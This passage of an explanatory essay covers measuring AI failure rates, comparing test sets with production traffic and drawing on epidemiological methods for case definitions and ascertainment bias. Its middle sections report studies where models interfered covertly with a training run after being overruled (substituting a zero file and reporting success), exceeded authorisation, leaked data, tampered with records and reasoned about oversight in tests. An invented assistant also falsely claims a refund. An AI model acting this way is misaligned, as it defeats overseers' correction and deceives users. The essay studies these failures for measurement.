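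OpenAI does use a fixed correction in another test, which looks for harmful stereotypes by comparing a model's answers to users with typically male and typically female names. The test uses more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI describes them as ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the score by 10 to estimate the expected bias. Dividing every model's score by 10 doesn't affect comparisons between models. But the estimate is correct only if the prompts exaggerate bias tenfold for each new model, and the hate ratio changed almost ninefold across four models.

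Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible correction. For each kind of failure, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the test and production rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. Seven of the nine predictions were within a factor of about 2.1. The other two were far too low. The predicted rate for non-violent wrongdoing was 0.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 11.4, while for extremism the predicted rate was 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same production rates as GPT-5.2 gives a closer answer for five of the nine. The challenging set thus added little to what OpenAI already knew from past traffic, and a tester without production data couldn't have fitted the lines.

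### Zeros and wrong directions

All four models had a 0.0% failure rate on the extremism prompts, but extremist content appeared in production at rates between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4 also had no failures on the non-violent wrongdoing prompts, but in production it failed this way in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses, so a sample of 700,000 would contain about 80 such failures. A zero on the challenging set therefore didn't mean that a failure was absent in production, or even that it was the rarest. GPT-5.5 later failed on 7.5% of the extremism prompts.

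A test that gets a failure's rate wrong could still be useful if it correctly showed whether the rate rose or fell from one model to the next. The direction matters because OpenAI uses the challenging set in launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Of the 13 large changes mentioned earlier, the challenging set got the direction right for seven, and the random sample of past conversations got it right for 12.

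Three of the challenging set's six misses were for extremism, where its score stayed at zero. Without extremism, the challenging set would be right on seven of ten changes and the random sample on nine, so the size of the gap depends heavily on one category. In the other three misses, the challenging set's score moved in the opposite direction from the production rate. For example, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The random sample missed that change too. For the 14 smaller changes, the challenging set was right nine times and the random sample eight.

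### Behaviour that appears mostly in tests

Williams and colleagues also publish both kinds of rate for metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how people are overseeing it. They found metagaming in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's production conversations, in 62% of transcripts from a collection of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing unauthorised aims), and in 76% of transcripts from tests for reward hacking. The two test rates are about 520 and 630 times the production rate.

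Here the test setting may itself cause the behaviour, since a model may be more likely to reason about graders when it recognises a test. When a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled nearly all of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of the production conversations.

The 62% also depends on the mix of tests. The collection has 15 datasets, with metagaming rates from 0% to 96%. The dataset with the highest rate supplies about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and without it the overall rate would be about 11%. The number of transcripts from each dataset was not based on ordinary use.

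OpenAI used a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to build a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In separate coding tests, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, but still at a low rate.

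The improvement from Sol to Astra also looks smaller on ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A reader who saw only the incident-based test, where the rate fell from 48% to zero, would expect a much larger drop. Both results can be correct, because the flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour and the incident-based test covers only one.

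### Twenty runs of one scenario

For many published failure rates, nobody has measured the corresponding rate in use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports one such set of rates. The researchers invented scenarios in which a misbehaving AI agent could do harm, ran models through them using Petri, and revised the scenarios as they searched for failures. To estimate frequency, they then stopped revising the scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model, with GPT-5.5 as the grader.

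In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an upcoming training run that will remove some of a model's capacity for introspection. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted its right to post messages. The training program will load a file from a certain folder without checking it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs. It did so covertly in 11 of them, for example by substituting a file of zeros and reporting a normal run, and told the team in the other eight. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

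Lynch and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals for their rates. A Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*, where the standard deviation for *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Unlike the simpler interval described earlier, it has a sensible width even when none or all of the runs fail. The interval is about 76% to 99% for 19 of 20, and about 34% to 74% for 11 of 20. For 0 of 20, it extends up to 16%, so a model that never sabotaged the training run in 20 runs might still do so one time in seven.

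The interval shows how much the rate could change if the researchers drew another 20 runs with the same scenario, model and grader. As Lynch and colleagues point out, it doesn't account for the grader's mistakes. It also doesn't account for the choice of scenario, which can matter more. In another of their scenarios, a company publishes a misleading safety result, and a run counts as a failure if the model sends confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in none of its 20 runs. Its failure rate was higher in earlier drafts of the scenario, where a human colleague played a more active part.

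The same model's results also vary greatly between scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run 19 times in 20 but leaked confidential information only once in 20. In a third scenario, where a company founder is hiding a payment to himself, it tampered with the records six times in 20.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they were looking for interesting failures and often tailored details of the scenarios to the models they were working with. Another model's low rate may only mean that they hadn't found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. They developed the training scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the search partly explains Gemini's high rate. But discounting the models used in development doesn't correct the comparison. Much of the work on the fraud scenario used Opus 4.5, which tampered with records in only two of 20 runs, while DeepSeek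 V4 did so in all 20.

Gemini may also have behaved differently because it suspected a test. It raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs on the training scenario. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference.

Converting 11 covert interventions in 20 runs into a prevalence requires knowing how often real agents meet a situation like this one. The closest evidence concerns a different model and a different measure. GPT-5.5 interfered in seven of its 20 runs (35%), each time openly. When OpenAI simulated that model's work on internal coding tasks, its monitor rated 0.01% of cases at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest. Openly pausing a job might not reach either level, so dividing 35% by 0.01% would not measure the error. Still, the low rate of serious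 flags does not support treating 35% as a rate for ordinary coding work.

Small changes to a test can also change the measured failure rate substantially. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. The prompt stated that the developer would use "non-compliant" labels to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 attempts. With a stricter definition of compliance, its error rate fell to 6.7%, but it gave no usable label in 75.6% of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8, allowing longer answers raised the measured error rate from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the original limit had cut off some answers before the label.

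### The same model under different searchers

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a failure rate can depend on which model does the searching. In CART, a Microsoft program, one model (the Challenger) writes test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third (the Judge) decides whether each answer is a failure. The results guide the next prompts. The researchers tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 pairings of seven Challengers and seven Judges.

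Kimi's failure rate ranged from 8.1%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as Challenger and Claude Opus 4.8 as Judge, to 77.0%, with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and Gemini as Judge. When the researchers used the original prompts from their collection without a Challenger, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge. The choice of Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 pairings, and the choice of Judge for only 5.6%. The rest came from particular combinations of Challenger and Judge or from chance. The researchers can't separate the two because they ran each pairing only once.

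CART raises the observed failure rate partly by returning to risk categories where it has already found failures. In one run of 99 tests, it tried each of 12 categories once and found nothing. It found the first failure on test 13, and used 58 of the last 87 tests on two categories. Suppose a model fails 60% of tests in two categories and 5% in the other ten. Testing this model evenly across categories would give an overall failure rate of about 14%, while putting two thirds of the tests in the two worst categories would give about 42%.

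Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that a category's share of the tests is not its real-world prevalence, and that their failure rates describe only what the search found. They also show that the rates stabilize as testing continues. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average failure rate across the seven Judges was 57.7% after 225 cases and 57.8% after 285. The other six Challengers averaged between 13% and 26% on the same model. A longer run with GPT-5.5 would not bring its rate closer to theirs or to the rate in ordinary use.

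## How should a failure be defined once the first cases have been seen?

Even for a fixed set of outputs, the number of failures depends on the case definition. In Anthropic's training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate is 95% if any interference counts and 55% if only covert interference does. Testers usually write the definition after seeing the first case, so they can easily fit it too closely to that case. Epidemiologists have the same problem at the start of an outbreak and have rules for dealing with it.

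### How outbreak investigators define a case

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches investigators to write down criteria for who counts as a case and to apply them to everyone in the same way. According to CDC's *Lesson 6*, the clinical criteria should be simple and objective, such as "three or more loose bowel movements per day". In an outbreak, investigators add limits on person, place and time. CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* gives the example of a student at a particular high school whose fever and cough began between January 4 and 24, 2023.

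A definition's limits depend on what the count is for. CDC's *Lesson 1* compares two definitions of listeriosis, a bacterial infection. Both require a matching illness and the bacterium in a sample from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. The national definition has no limits on place or date, so officials can use it to compare counties and years. The definition for an outbreak in North Carolina covered only residents of Winston-Salem who fell ill between October 24, 2000 and January 4, 2001.

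A broad definition catches nearly all the true cases but also some other illnesses. For example, a suspected case of rubella is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which also fits measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Health officials accept those false alarms when missing a case would be dangerous. Someone looking for the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak needs a strict definition, such as one that requires a laboratory test, because including people with diarrhoea from another cause would make the comparison between the sick and the healthy less accurate. That definition undercounts cases if some patients never take the test.

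Disease investigators often use both broad and narrow definitions by grading cases. In the CDC's 1996 definition of measles, anyone with a fever and a rash is a suspected case. A probable case has a rash for at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, runny nose or red eyes, but no informative laboratory result. A confirmed case has a positive laboratory result, or has the full set of symptoms and a link to another confirmed case. In many investigations, investigators count all the grades early on, when they want to see how far the disease has spread, and drop the weaker grades when they test explanations. For AIDS and SARS, which were new diseases, investigators started with a narrow definition to be sure they were describing the right illness, and broadened it once a laboratory test existed.

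Revising a definition can change which patients count as cases without changing the number of cases. In 1989, doctors saw a new syndrome that combined severe muscle pain with a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The first definition required at least 2,000 eosinophils per cubic millimetre and no other known cause. The revised definition lowered the threshold to 1,000 but added muscle pain severe enough to limit the patient's activities. The CDC's course applies both definitions to seven suspected patients. Each counts four of them as cases, but the revision drops a patient with 2,064 eosinophils and milder pain and adds one with 1,670 and severe pain.

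### Keeping the suspected cause out

CDC warns against the common mistake of putting the suspected cause into the case definition when the investigation is supposed to test that cause. Suppose 100 people work in the west wing of a building and 100 work elsewhere in it, and ten in each group fall ill. The illness rate is the same in both groups, but an investigator who defines a case as illness in someone from the west wing will find ten cases there and none elsewhere.

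The rule applies only to causes under test. The CDC's first definition of SARS, in March 2003, required fever, respiratory symptoms, and either close contact with a suspected patient or travel to an affected area. The contact-or-travel requirement helped separate SARS from the many other illnesses with those symptoms. But nobody could use the resulting cases to show that contact spreads the disease, since every patient without a travel history had contact by definition.

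Jackson and Griffin's *Designing and Conducting Analytic Studies in the Field*, in the CDC's field epidemiology manual, describes an investigation that kept the definition of a case separate from the suspected cause. In November 2014, a surveillance system detected genetically similar *Listeria* samples from different patients. A questionnaire on more than 500 foods didn't reveal the source. Then one patient's wife mentioned that he had eaten packaged caramel apples, and the interviewer remembered another patient saying the same. Four of five more patients had eaten them too. The investigators then used targeted questions to compare the outbreak's patients with people infected with unrelated strains. That comparison, together with tests on the apples and the packing facility, confirmed the source. The comparison was informative because the investigators had defined cases by the bacterium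 and not by the food. Jackson and Griffin advise investigators to use such comparisons mainly to test hypotheses, and to find the hypotheses beforehand, for example through long interviews with a few patients.

### The Texas sharpshooter

The limits in a case definition also determine the denominator of the rate, which is the number of people who could have been cases. An investigator who sets those limits after seeing where the cases are can produce almost any rate. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman compared such an investigator to a Texas sharpshooter "who first fires his bullet and only then draws the target".

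Suppose a town has 20 streets with 100 residents each, and ten residents develop cancer over a decade. Three of the ten live on the same street, within a group of six neighbouring houses.

| Boundary | Residents | Cases | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town | 2,000 | 10 | 5 |
| The street | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| The six houses | 15 | 3 | 200 |

Moving the boundary from the street to the six houses removes 85 healthy people without adding a case, so the rate rises from six times the town's average to 40 times. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012) call this boundary shrinkage in *Cancer clusters in the USA*. It can happen without bad faith. Goodman, LaKind and colleagues (2014) note in *Cancer Cluster Investigations* that the boundaries of a suspected cluster often follow the known patients' social or neighbourhood networks, which can leave out people who had the same exposure and stayed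 healthy.

A significance test doesn't solve the problem. If the ten cases fall on streets at random, a street named in advance has about a 1% chance of getting three or more, so three cases there would look like strong evidence of a local cause. But the chance that at least one of the 20 streets gets three or more is 22%, so among 50 such towns, about 11 would have a street like this with no local cause. *Case Studies in Environmental Medicine (CSEM)*, from the US agency for toxic substances (ATSDR), calls it almost inevitable that some schools, church groups and neighbourhoods will have clusters of chronic disease.

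The number of possible targets grows quickly when investigators also choose among diseases. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 cancers by county in Minnesota that found 100,000 "clusters". The rate was at least double the state's in 10,000 of them, and 1,500 were statistically significant.

### What cancer-cluster investigations found

In his keynote at a 1989 conference on disease clusters, published in 1990, Rothman argued that studying individual clusters doesn't advance the understanding of disease. He objected that the population is chosen after the cases are seen, that clusters contain too few cases, that reports often lump different diseases together, that the suspected exposures are vague, and that publicity makes it hard to collect unbiased data.

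Two decades later, Goodman, Naiman and colleagues collected 428 state and federal investigations of suspected community clusters, covering 567 cancers or groups of cancers. To avoid redrawing the target, they generally called a cluster confirmed only if the cancer that had prompted the concern was significantly more common than expected in the group of people originally named. Of the 567, 72 (13%) met this standard. Some of those may be due to chance, since 567 tests at the usual 5% level would produce up to 28 false positives.

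Only three investigations linked the cancers to a suspected exposure, and only one established a clear cause. In that one, near Charleston, South Carolina, 12 of 19 people with cancer of the lining of the lung had worked at a naval shipyard, where exposure to asbestos was already a known risk. The other two, of childhood cancers in Woburn, Massachusetts, and Toms River, New Jersey, found weaker associations that nobody has confirmed elsewhere.

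Other clusters did reveal real causes. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues themselves mention cancers among asbestos workers and a rare vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken the drug diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy. These patients shared an occupation or an unusual exposure, not just an address. A neighbourhood cluster can also be informative if the excess is large enough. In a Turkish village of 800 people, 20 died in four years of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer, and investigators traced the deaths to a mineral in the soil and buildings. No plausible redrawing of the village boundary could produce an excess that large.

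Gawande (1999) wrote in *Cancer Cluster Myth* that scientists had tried and failed to confirm environmental causes for the cancer clusters that alarm residents. In reply, the epidemiologist Dick Clapp (2006) objected to routinely dismissing such alarms. He described a thyroid cancer cluster that he considered real and probably explained, although a student who looked for further evidence of radioactive iodine releases couldn't obtain all the records. Investigations can also uncover unrelated health problems or answer a community's worries. These are good reasons to investigate a cluster, but they don't make the rate inside a boundary drawn around the cases a fair estimate.

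The CDC's definition of a cluster has moved towards comparing cases with an expected number. In 1990 it included any unusual grouping, "real or perceived", that someone reported to a health agency. CDC's *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations* now requires more cases than expected, of the same cancer or of cancers with related causes, within a group of people, an area and a defined period. The agency's current advice to health departments, *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (2022), replaced a 2013 version in which officials, as in earlier guidance, checked whether an excess existed before considering a full study of its cause.

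### Descriptions of failing groups

Machine-learning researchers can make the sharpshooter's mistake when they describe where a model fails. A slice is a group of inputs with something in common, such as photographs of stop signs in snow. Slice discovery programs find groups of test inputs on which a model makes many errors, and a person then describes what the inputs in each group share. *Where Does My Model Underperform* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions were true.

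Researchers trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of images in which it often missed an object. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly, giving 180 descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza".

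The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description, and found enough for 136 of the 180. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the same object in general. Of the 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors, but only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant.

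Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. For the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot had made, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. Johnson and colleagues suggest an explanation much like boundary shrinkage. The programs favour groups with many errors, so they may show a person mostly the failures among images of broccoli on pizza and leave out the successes. The description fits the images the person saw, but the model may do no worse than usual on the whole class.

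People also defined the same failures differently. Three students described each group, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the groups that the programs had made. For 30%, all three differed.

The study was small and used one image model. To find matching images, the researchers ranked candidates by similarity to the description, so the results describe typical members of each class better than unusual ones. Still, Madras and colleagues found many false patterns in their later work on language models, which supports the same conclusion.

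### Writing a definition for a model failure

In an invented example, a customer of a travel company cancels a trip because her father is ill, and the company's chat assistant tells her that it has sent her refund when it hasn't. A tester who reads this index case suspects that the assistant makes false claims like this more often to customers in distress, and writes two versions of a case definition.

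| | Broad | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Says or implies that the company has sent a refund or is processing one | Says outright that the company has sent a refund |
| Check | The assistant's log shows no refund request | The log shows no refund request, and the payment records show no refund |
| Product and dates | The company's chat assistant, June 1 to 30 | The same |
| Class of inputs | Conversations whose opening message asks for a refund | The same |

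The wording of the reply and the checks correspond to the clinical criteria, and the product, the dates and the opening message correspond to place, time and person. Neither version mentions illness, because the tester wants to find out whether illness matters. A conversation counts once, however many false claims it contains.

Graders apply the broad version to every reply in the sample, then look up payment records only for the replies that meet it. A reply whose wording fits the strict version can count as suspected until the payment record arrives, and is then either confirmed as a strict case or ruled out as one. Graders will misapply even a clear rule, and their errors matter a great deal when the failure is rare, as discussed below.

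The tester defines the class by the customer's opening message because it is written before the assistant answers. The customer's later messages depend partly on what the assistant has said. A class based on the assistant's behaviour is even worse. Suppose the tester counted only conversations in which the assistant discusses the status of a refund. In June the assistant discusses it in all 2,000 sampled requests and makes 14 strict false claims, a rate of 0.7%. In July a new version passes 1,500 of 2,000 requests to human staff and makes seven false claims in the other 500. The rate has doubled to 1.4%, although a customer who asks for a refund is now half as likely to receive a false claim.

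### How the rate moves with the definition

Suppose the tester draws the 2,000 June conversations at random from all those in the class, leaving out the index case, and gets these results:

| Opening message | Conversations | Broad failures | Strict failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions illness or a death | 200 | 20 (10%) | 8 (4%) |
| Does not | 1,800 | 40 (2.2%) | 6 (0.33%) |
| All | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 14 (0.7%) |

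The failure rate for refund requests is 3% under the broad definition and 0.7% under the strict one. Sampling error can't account for the difference, since the 95% Wilson interval for the strict rate (14 in 2,000) is about 0.4% to 1.2%. If one conversation in 25 opens with a refund request, strict failures among those requests make up 0.028% of all the assistant's conversations. A tester who wanted a large number could instead report the 10% rate of broad failures among customers who mention illness or a death, which is about 360 times as high and comes from the same sample.

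Because the definition leaves out illness, the suspected cause, the tester can also check whether illness makes the failure more likely. Under the strict version, the failure rate is 12 times as high when the opening message mentions illness or a death. Under the broad version it is only 4.5 times as high, perhaps because the broad cases include vague reassurances that the assistant gives to everyone. The strict ratio is based on fewer cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 34. If the definition had required illness, the tester would have found eight failures in 200 conversations, missed the other six, and had no other rate to compare with.

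### Freezing the wording

Some replies will be hard to classify, such as "your refund should reach you soon, as we've taken care of it". If the sample contains ten of these in addition to the 14 clear cases, the strict rate is 0.7% without them and 1.2% with them. Either choice is reasonable, but a tester who has already seen both totals can pick the more convenient one. The tester should try out the definition on older conversations, add a ruling and an example for each kind of doubtful reply, and then freeze the definition before drawing the sample. OpenAI similarly finalized its graders' instructions before measuring failures in ChatGPT traffic.

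A frozen definition can still be revised later. CDC changed its definition of SARS several times between March and December 2003 as it learned more about the disease. But a new definition can change the count by itself, and CDC lists this among the reasons reported cases can rise without an outbreak. If the tester rewrites the refund definition in July, comparing June with July requires regrading June's saved conversations under the new wording. If the June results prompted the change, those conversations are no longer fresh data for the new definition, so the tester needs another sample to estimate the failure rate under it.

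The same applies to a class of inputs that the tester notices in the results. Suppose five of the 14 strict failures concern ferry bookings, and the sample contains only 25 refund requests for ferries. The observed failure rate for ferries is 20%, but the tester singled out ferries because several of the failures involved them. If ferries are no different from other bookings, another 25 requests would contain 0.2 failures on average. Finding none in 25 wouldn't rule out a higher rate for ferries, because even a true rate of 5% would produce that result 28% of the time. The tester would need about 60 new ferry requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate were 5%.

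## What happens when cases are found through other cases?

Finding one failure often leads to finding others. For example, a customer complains, the company reads similar conversations, and a failure in one of them suggests where to look next. This can produce ascertainment bias, the selection bias that arises when how cases are found depends on the outcome being counted. Geneticists have dealt with this problem for more than a century, because they usually learn about a family with a rare disease when one member falls ill. They call the person who brings the family into a study the proband, the counterpart of an index case.

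### Counting brothers and sisters

Suppose that a trait appears only in children who inherit a gene from both parents, and that both parents in each family carry one copy. Each child then has a 1/4 chance of the trait. Of 16 such families with two children each, on average nine have no affected child, six have one and one has two, so eight of the 32 children, or 25%, are affected. But a geneticist who finds families through patients misses the nine families with no affected child. The other seven families have 14 children, of whom eight, or 57%, are affected.

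If each child is affected with probability *p* and families have *s* children, the share of children affected in families with at least one affected child is *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)ˢ). With *p* = 1/4, this is 43% for families of three children and 26% for families of ten. The error is smaller for large families because fewer of them have no affected children and are left out.

In 1912, the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg published a correction in which the geneticist takes each affected child in turn and counts only that child's siblings. The six families with one affected child contribute six healthy siblings. The family with two contributes two affected siblings, because each child is counted once as the other's sibling. Two of the eight siblings are therefore affected, which matches the true rate of 25%. The method works because one child's inheritance doesn't influence the other's.

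This version suits a study that finds every patient independently. Motulsky, in *Formal Genetics of Humans*, describes it as a limiting case of Weinberg's proband method. In that method, the geneticist counts siblings only from the patients who brought a family into the study, not from those found later through a relative. The statistician R. A. Fisher addressed the general problem in his 1934 paper *The Effect of Methods of Ascertainment upon the Estimation of Frequencies*.

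The corrected 25% is still only the rate among children of two carriers. Albinism, which is inherited this way, affects about one person in 22,500 by Motulsky's figures. A patient's brother or sister is therefore more than 5,000 times as likely to have it as a person picked at random.

### Why the route matters

Many studies use a simpler correction that drops one affected child from each family. *Exploration of molecular genetic etiology for Korean cochlear implantees*, a study of inherited hearing loss, gives the formula as Σ(*r* − 1)/Σ(*s* − 1), where *r* is the number of affected children in a family and *s* the number of all children. Whether this gives the right answer depends on how the families came to notice. For the 16 families above, the results are:

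| Chance that a family enters the study | Affected share, all children | After dropping one affected child per family |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every family with an affected child | 57% | 14% |
| Twice as high with two affected children as with one | 63% | 25% |
| Four times as high with two as with one | 70% | 40% |

The correction is exact only in the middle row, where a family's chance of entering is proportional to its number of affected children. Motulsky relays an example in which an army examines all the conscripts born in one year, and each three-child family in the area has one child in that group. The army finds every family with three affected children, two thirds of those with two, and one third of those with one.

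Paterson, Seok and Vieland (2023), in *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*, measured the error by simulating two-child families. Penetrance, the chance that someone who carries a gene variant develops the disease, was set at 50%. Correcting the estimate by dropping one affected carrier per family gave the right average, 50%, when a family with two affected carriers was twice as likely to enter the sample as a family with one. The average was 38% when the family with two was 1.25 times as likely to enter, and 60% when it was three times as likely. Uncorrected estimates averaged 86% to 89%. They stayed above 70% even when the true penetrance was 5%, so they were almost useless for judging the real risk.

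Paterson and colleagues also tried a method that takes everyone's health as given and estimates penetrance from who carries the variant. Its estimates hardly depended on how families entered the study, but its estimates of low risks were too high in small samples. With 20 families and a true penetrance of 5%, the average estimate was 16.5%.

Geneticists often can't say how likely each family was to enter the sample. Motulsky notes that parents are more likely to take a second sick child to hospital if treatment helped the first. But in a German study of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, parents had learned from the first son that doctors could do nothing, so they didn't take his affected brothers to a doctor.

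Published case reports are worse, because doctors tend to write up striking families. In one pedigree, all nine sons of men with a rare skin disease had it and all five daughters didn't. If the gene were equally likely to pass to sons and daughters, the probability of that result would be 1 in 16,384, so the gene seems to be on the Y chromosome. But other families with very similar symptoms show ordinary inheritance, and Motulsky concludes that someone probably picked this pedigree out of an unknown number because it looked so odd, a kind of selection that no formula can correct for.

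### Cancer risk in BRCA carriers

Inherited faults in two genes, *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer enough that some women have preventive surgery. Researchers found the genes by studying families with many early cancers, and then used the same families to estimate the risk. Later studies started from individual patients or from volunteers. Levy-Lahad and Friedman (2007), in *Cancer risks among BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers*, compare the estimated risks of breast cancer by age 70, here with 95% intervals:

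| Starting point | *BRCA1* | *BRCA2* |
|---|---|---|
| Families with many early cases | 71% (53–82%) | 84% (43–95%) |
| Individual patients and their relatives | 65% (51–75%) | 45% (33–54%) |
| Ashkenazi Jewish volunteers | 56% (40–73%), both genes together | |

For both genes, the families with many early cases give the highest estimate, but the intervals overlap considerably. One study of American Ashkenazi patients who were not selected for family history tested their relatives directly and found risks nearly as high, at 69% for *BRCA1* and 74% for *BRCA2*. *Prevalence and penetrance of BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations in a population-based series* (2000), an early attempt to get figures for the general British population, found only 24 carriers among 1,435 patients. It estimated the *BRCA1* risk by age 80 at 48%, with an interval from 7% to 82%.

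Another possible explanation for the high figures is that families with many cancers share other genes or habits that raise the risk. In that case, 71% could be about right for a carrier in such a family and too high for carriers in general. Jackson, Weedon and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers*, tested this in UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers recruited without regard to family history of cancer. Among women with a harmful *BRCA1* variant, the estimated risk of breast cancer by age 60 was 44.7% for those whose mother, father or sibling had had the disease, and 22.8% for the rest. For *BRCA2* the figures were 24.1% and 17.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

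UK Biobank may understate the risk because women who died of cancer young could not volunteer in middle age. After critics objected to the modelled figures, the team published a reply with observed ones. Among carriers over 60, 33.9% of those with *BRCA1* variants and 24.4% of those with *BRCA2* variants had developed breast cancer by age 60. The team maintains that these figures are still lower than estimates from cancer clinics.

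Weinberg's method doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose carriers have a 20% risk in half of all families and a 60% risk in the other half, for an average of 40%. Three quarters of the patients come from the high-risk families. Carriers among the patients' sisters therefore have an average risk of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, even though the patients themselves are left out of the calculation. Levy-Lahad and Friedman make the same point about studies that start from individual patients, where a carrier's cancer is a sign that her relatives may have other risk factors.

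The useful rate depends on who will use it. Evans, Shenton and colleagues (2008), in *Penetrance estimates for BRCA1 and BRCA2 based on genetic testing*, argue that doctors should quote a woman a risk that reflects how much cancer there is in her family. But a health service planning to test everyone needs the average risk over all carriers.

### Long illnesses and early deaths

Doctors can also get a distorted view of a disease from their own patients. In *The Clinician's Illusion* (1984), Cohen and Cohen described the mistake of assuming that a disease runs the same course in everyone who gets it as it does in current patients. Suppose 100 people a year develop a disorder. Ninety recover in two months and ten stay ill for ten years. On an average day, 15 people have the short form and 100 have the long one. A doctor who sees a cross-section of them would conclude that 87% of cases are chronic,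 although only 10% of new cases are.

Someone who reviews a chatbot by picking messages at random from its logs will see long conversations too often, because a conversation with 50 messages is 50 times as likely to come up as a conversation with one. If long conversations fail more often, the share of failing conversations will be higher in the review than in the logs.

Early in an epidemic, most people who get tested are seriously ill, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* discusses this bias alongside one from reporting delays, which can make the disease look less deadly. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* puts the time from first symptoms to final outcome at about two to three weeks, long enough that most patients in a growing epidemic have neither died nor recovered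 when officials count them.

In a hypothetical outbreak, 10,000 people catch a virus and 100 of them will die. Doctors diagnose all 1,000 severe cases, including everyone who will die, but only 1,000 of the 9,000 mild ones. The eventual death rate among diagnosed patients is 5%, five times the true 1%. If only 40 have died so far, the current rate is 2%. This is closer to the true rate only because leaving out future deaths partly offsets leaving out most mild cases. The rate will rise as more patients die, even if the virus doesn't change.

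A better method is to follow people who enter the study before they have symptoms, such as the contacts of known patients. Their chance of being counted then doesn't depend on how ill they become. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to choose conversations before knowing how they turned out.

### Complaints and incident reports

Most public knowledge of AI failures in use comes from complaints and news stories. Databases such as the AI Incident Database collect these reports, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they hold only what someone has made public or chosen to submit. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database: the harm is detectable, someone recognises AI as the cause, a record survives, the record reaches a person who reports it, the database picks up the report, and the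 report fits the database's scope.

Small differences at each filter multiply into a large one. If one kind of harm is twice as likely as another to pass each of the six filters, it is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to reach the database. If the database then contains equal numbers of both, the second kind is actually 64 times as common as the first.

The filters favour some incidents over others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency seldom produce an event that anyone reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that relying on the media gives too much weight to large companies in English-speaking markets. The number of reports attached to an incident can also mislead. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of them, and one contributor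 said they stopped when new articles had nothing to add or when time ran out.

Trends in case counts are no more reliable than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. Companies' own counts of banned accounts or harmful content also rise when the companies invest more in detection.

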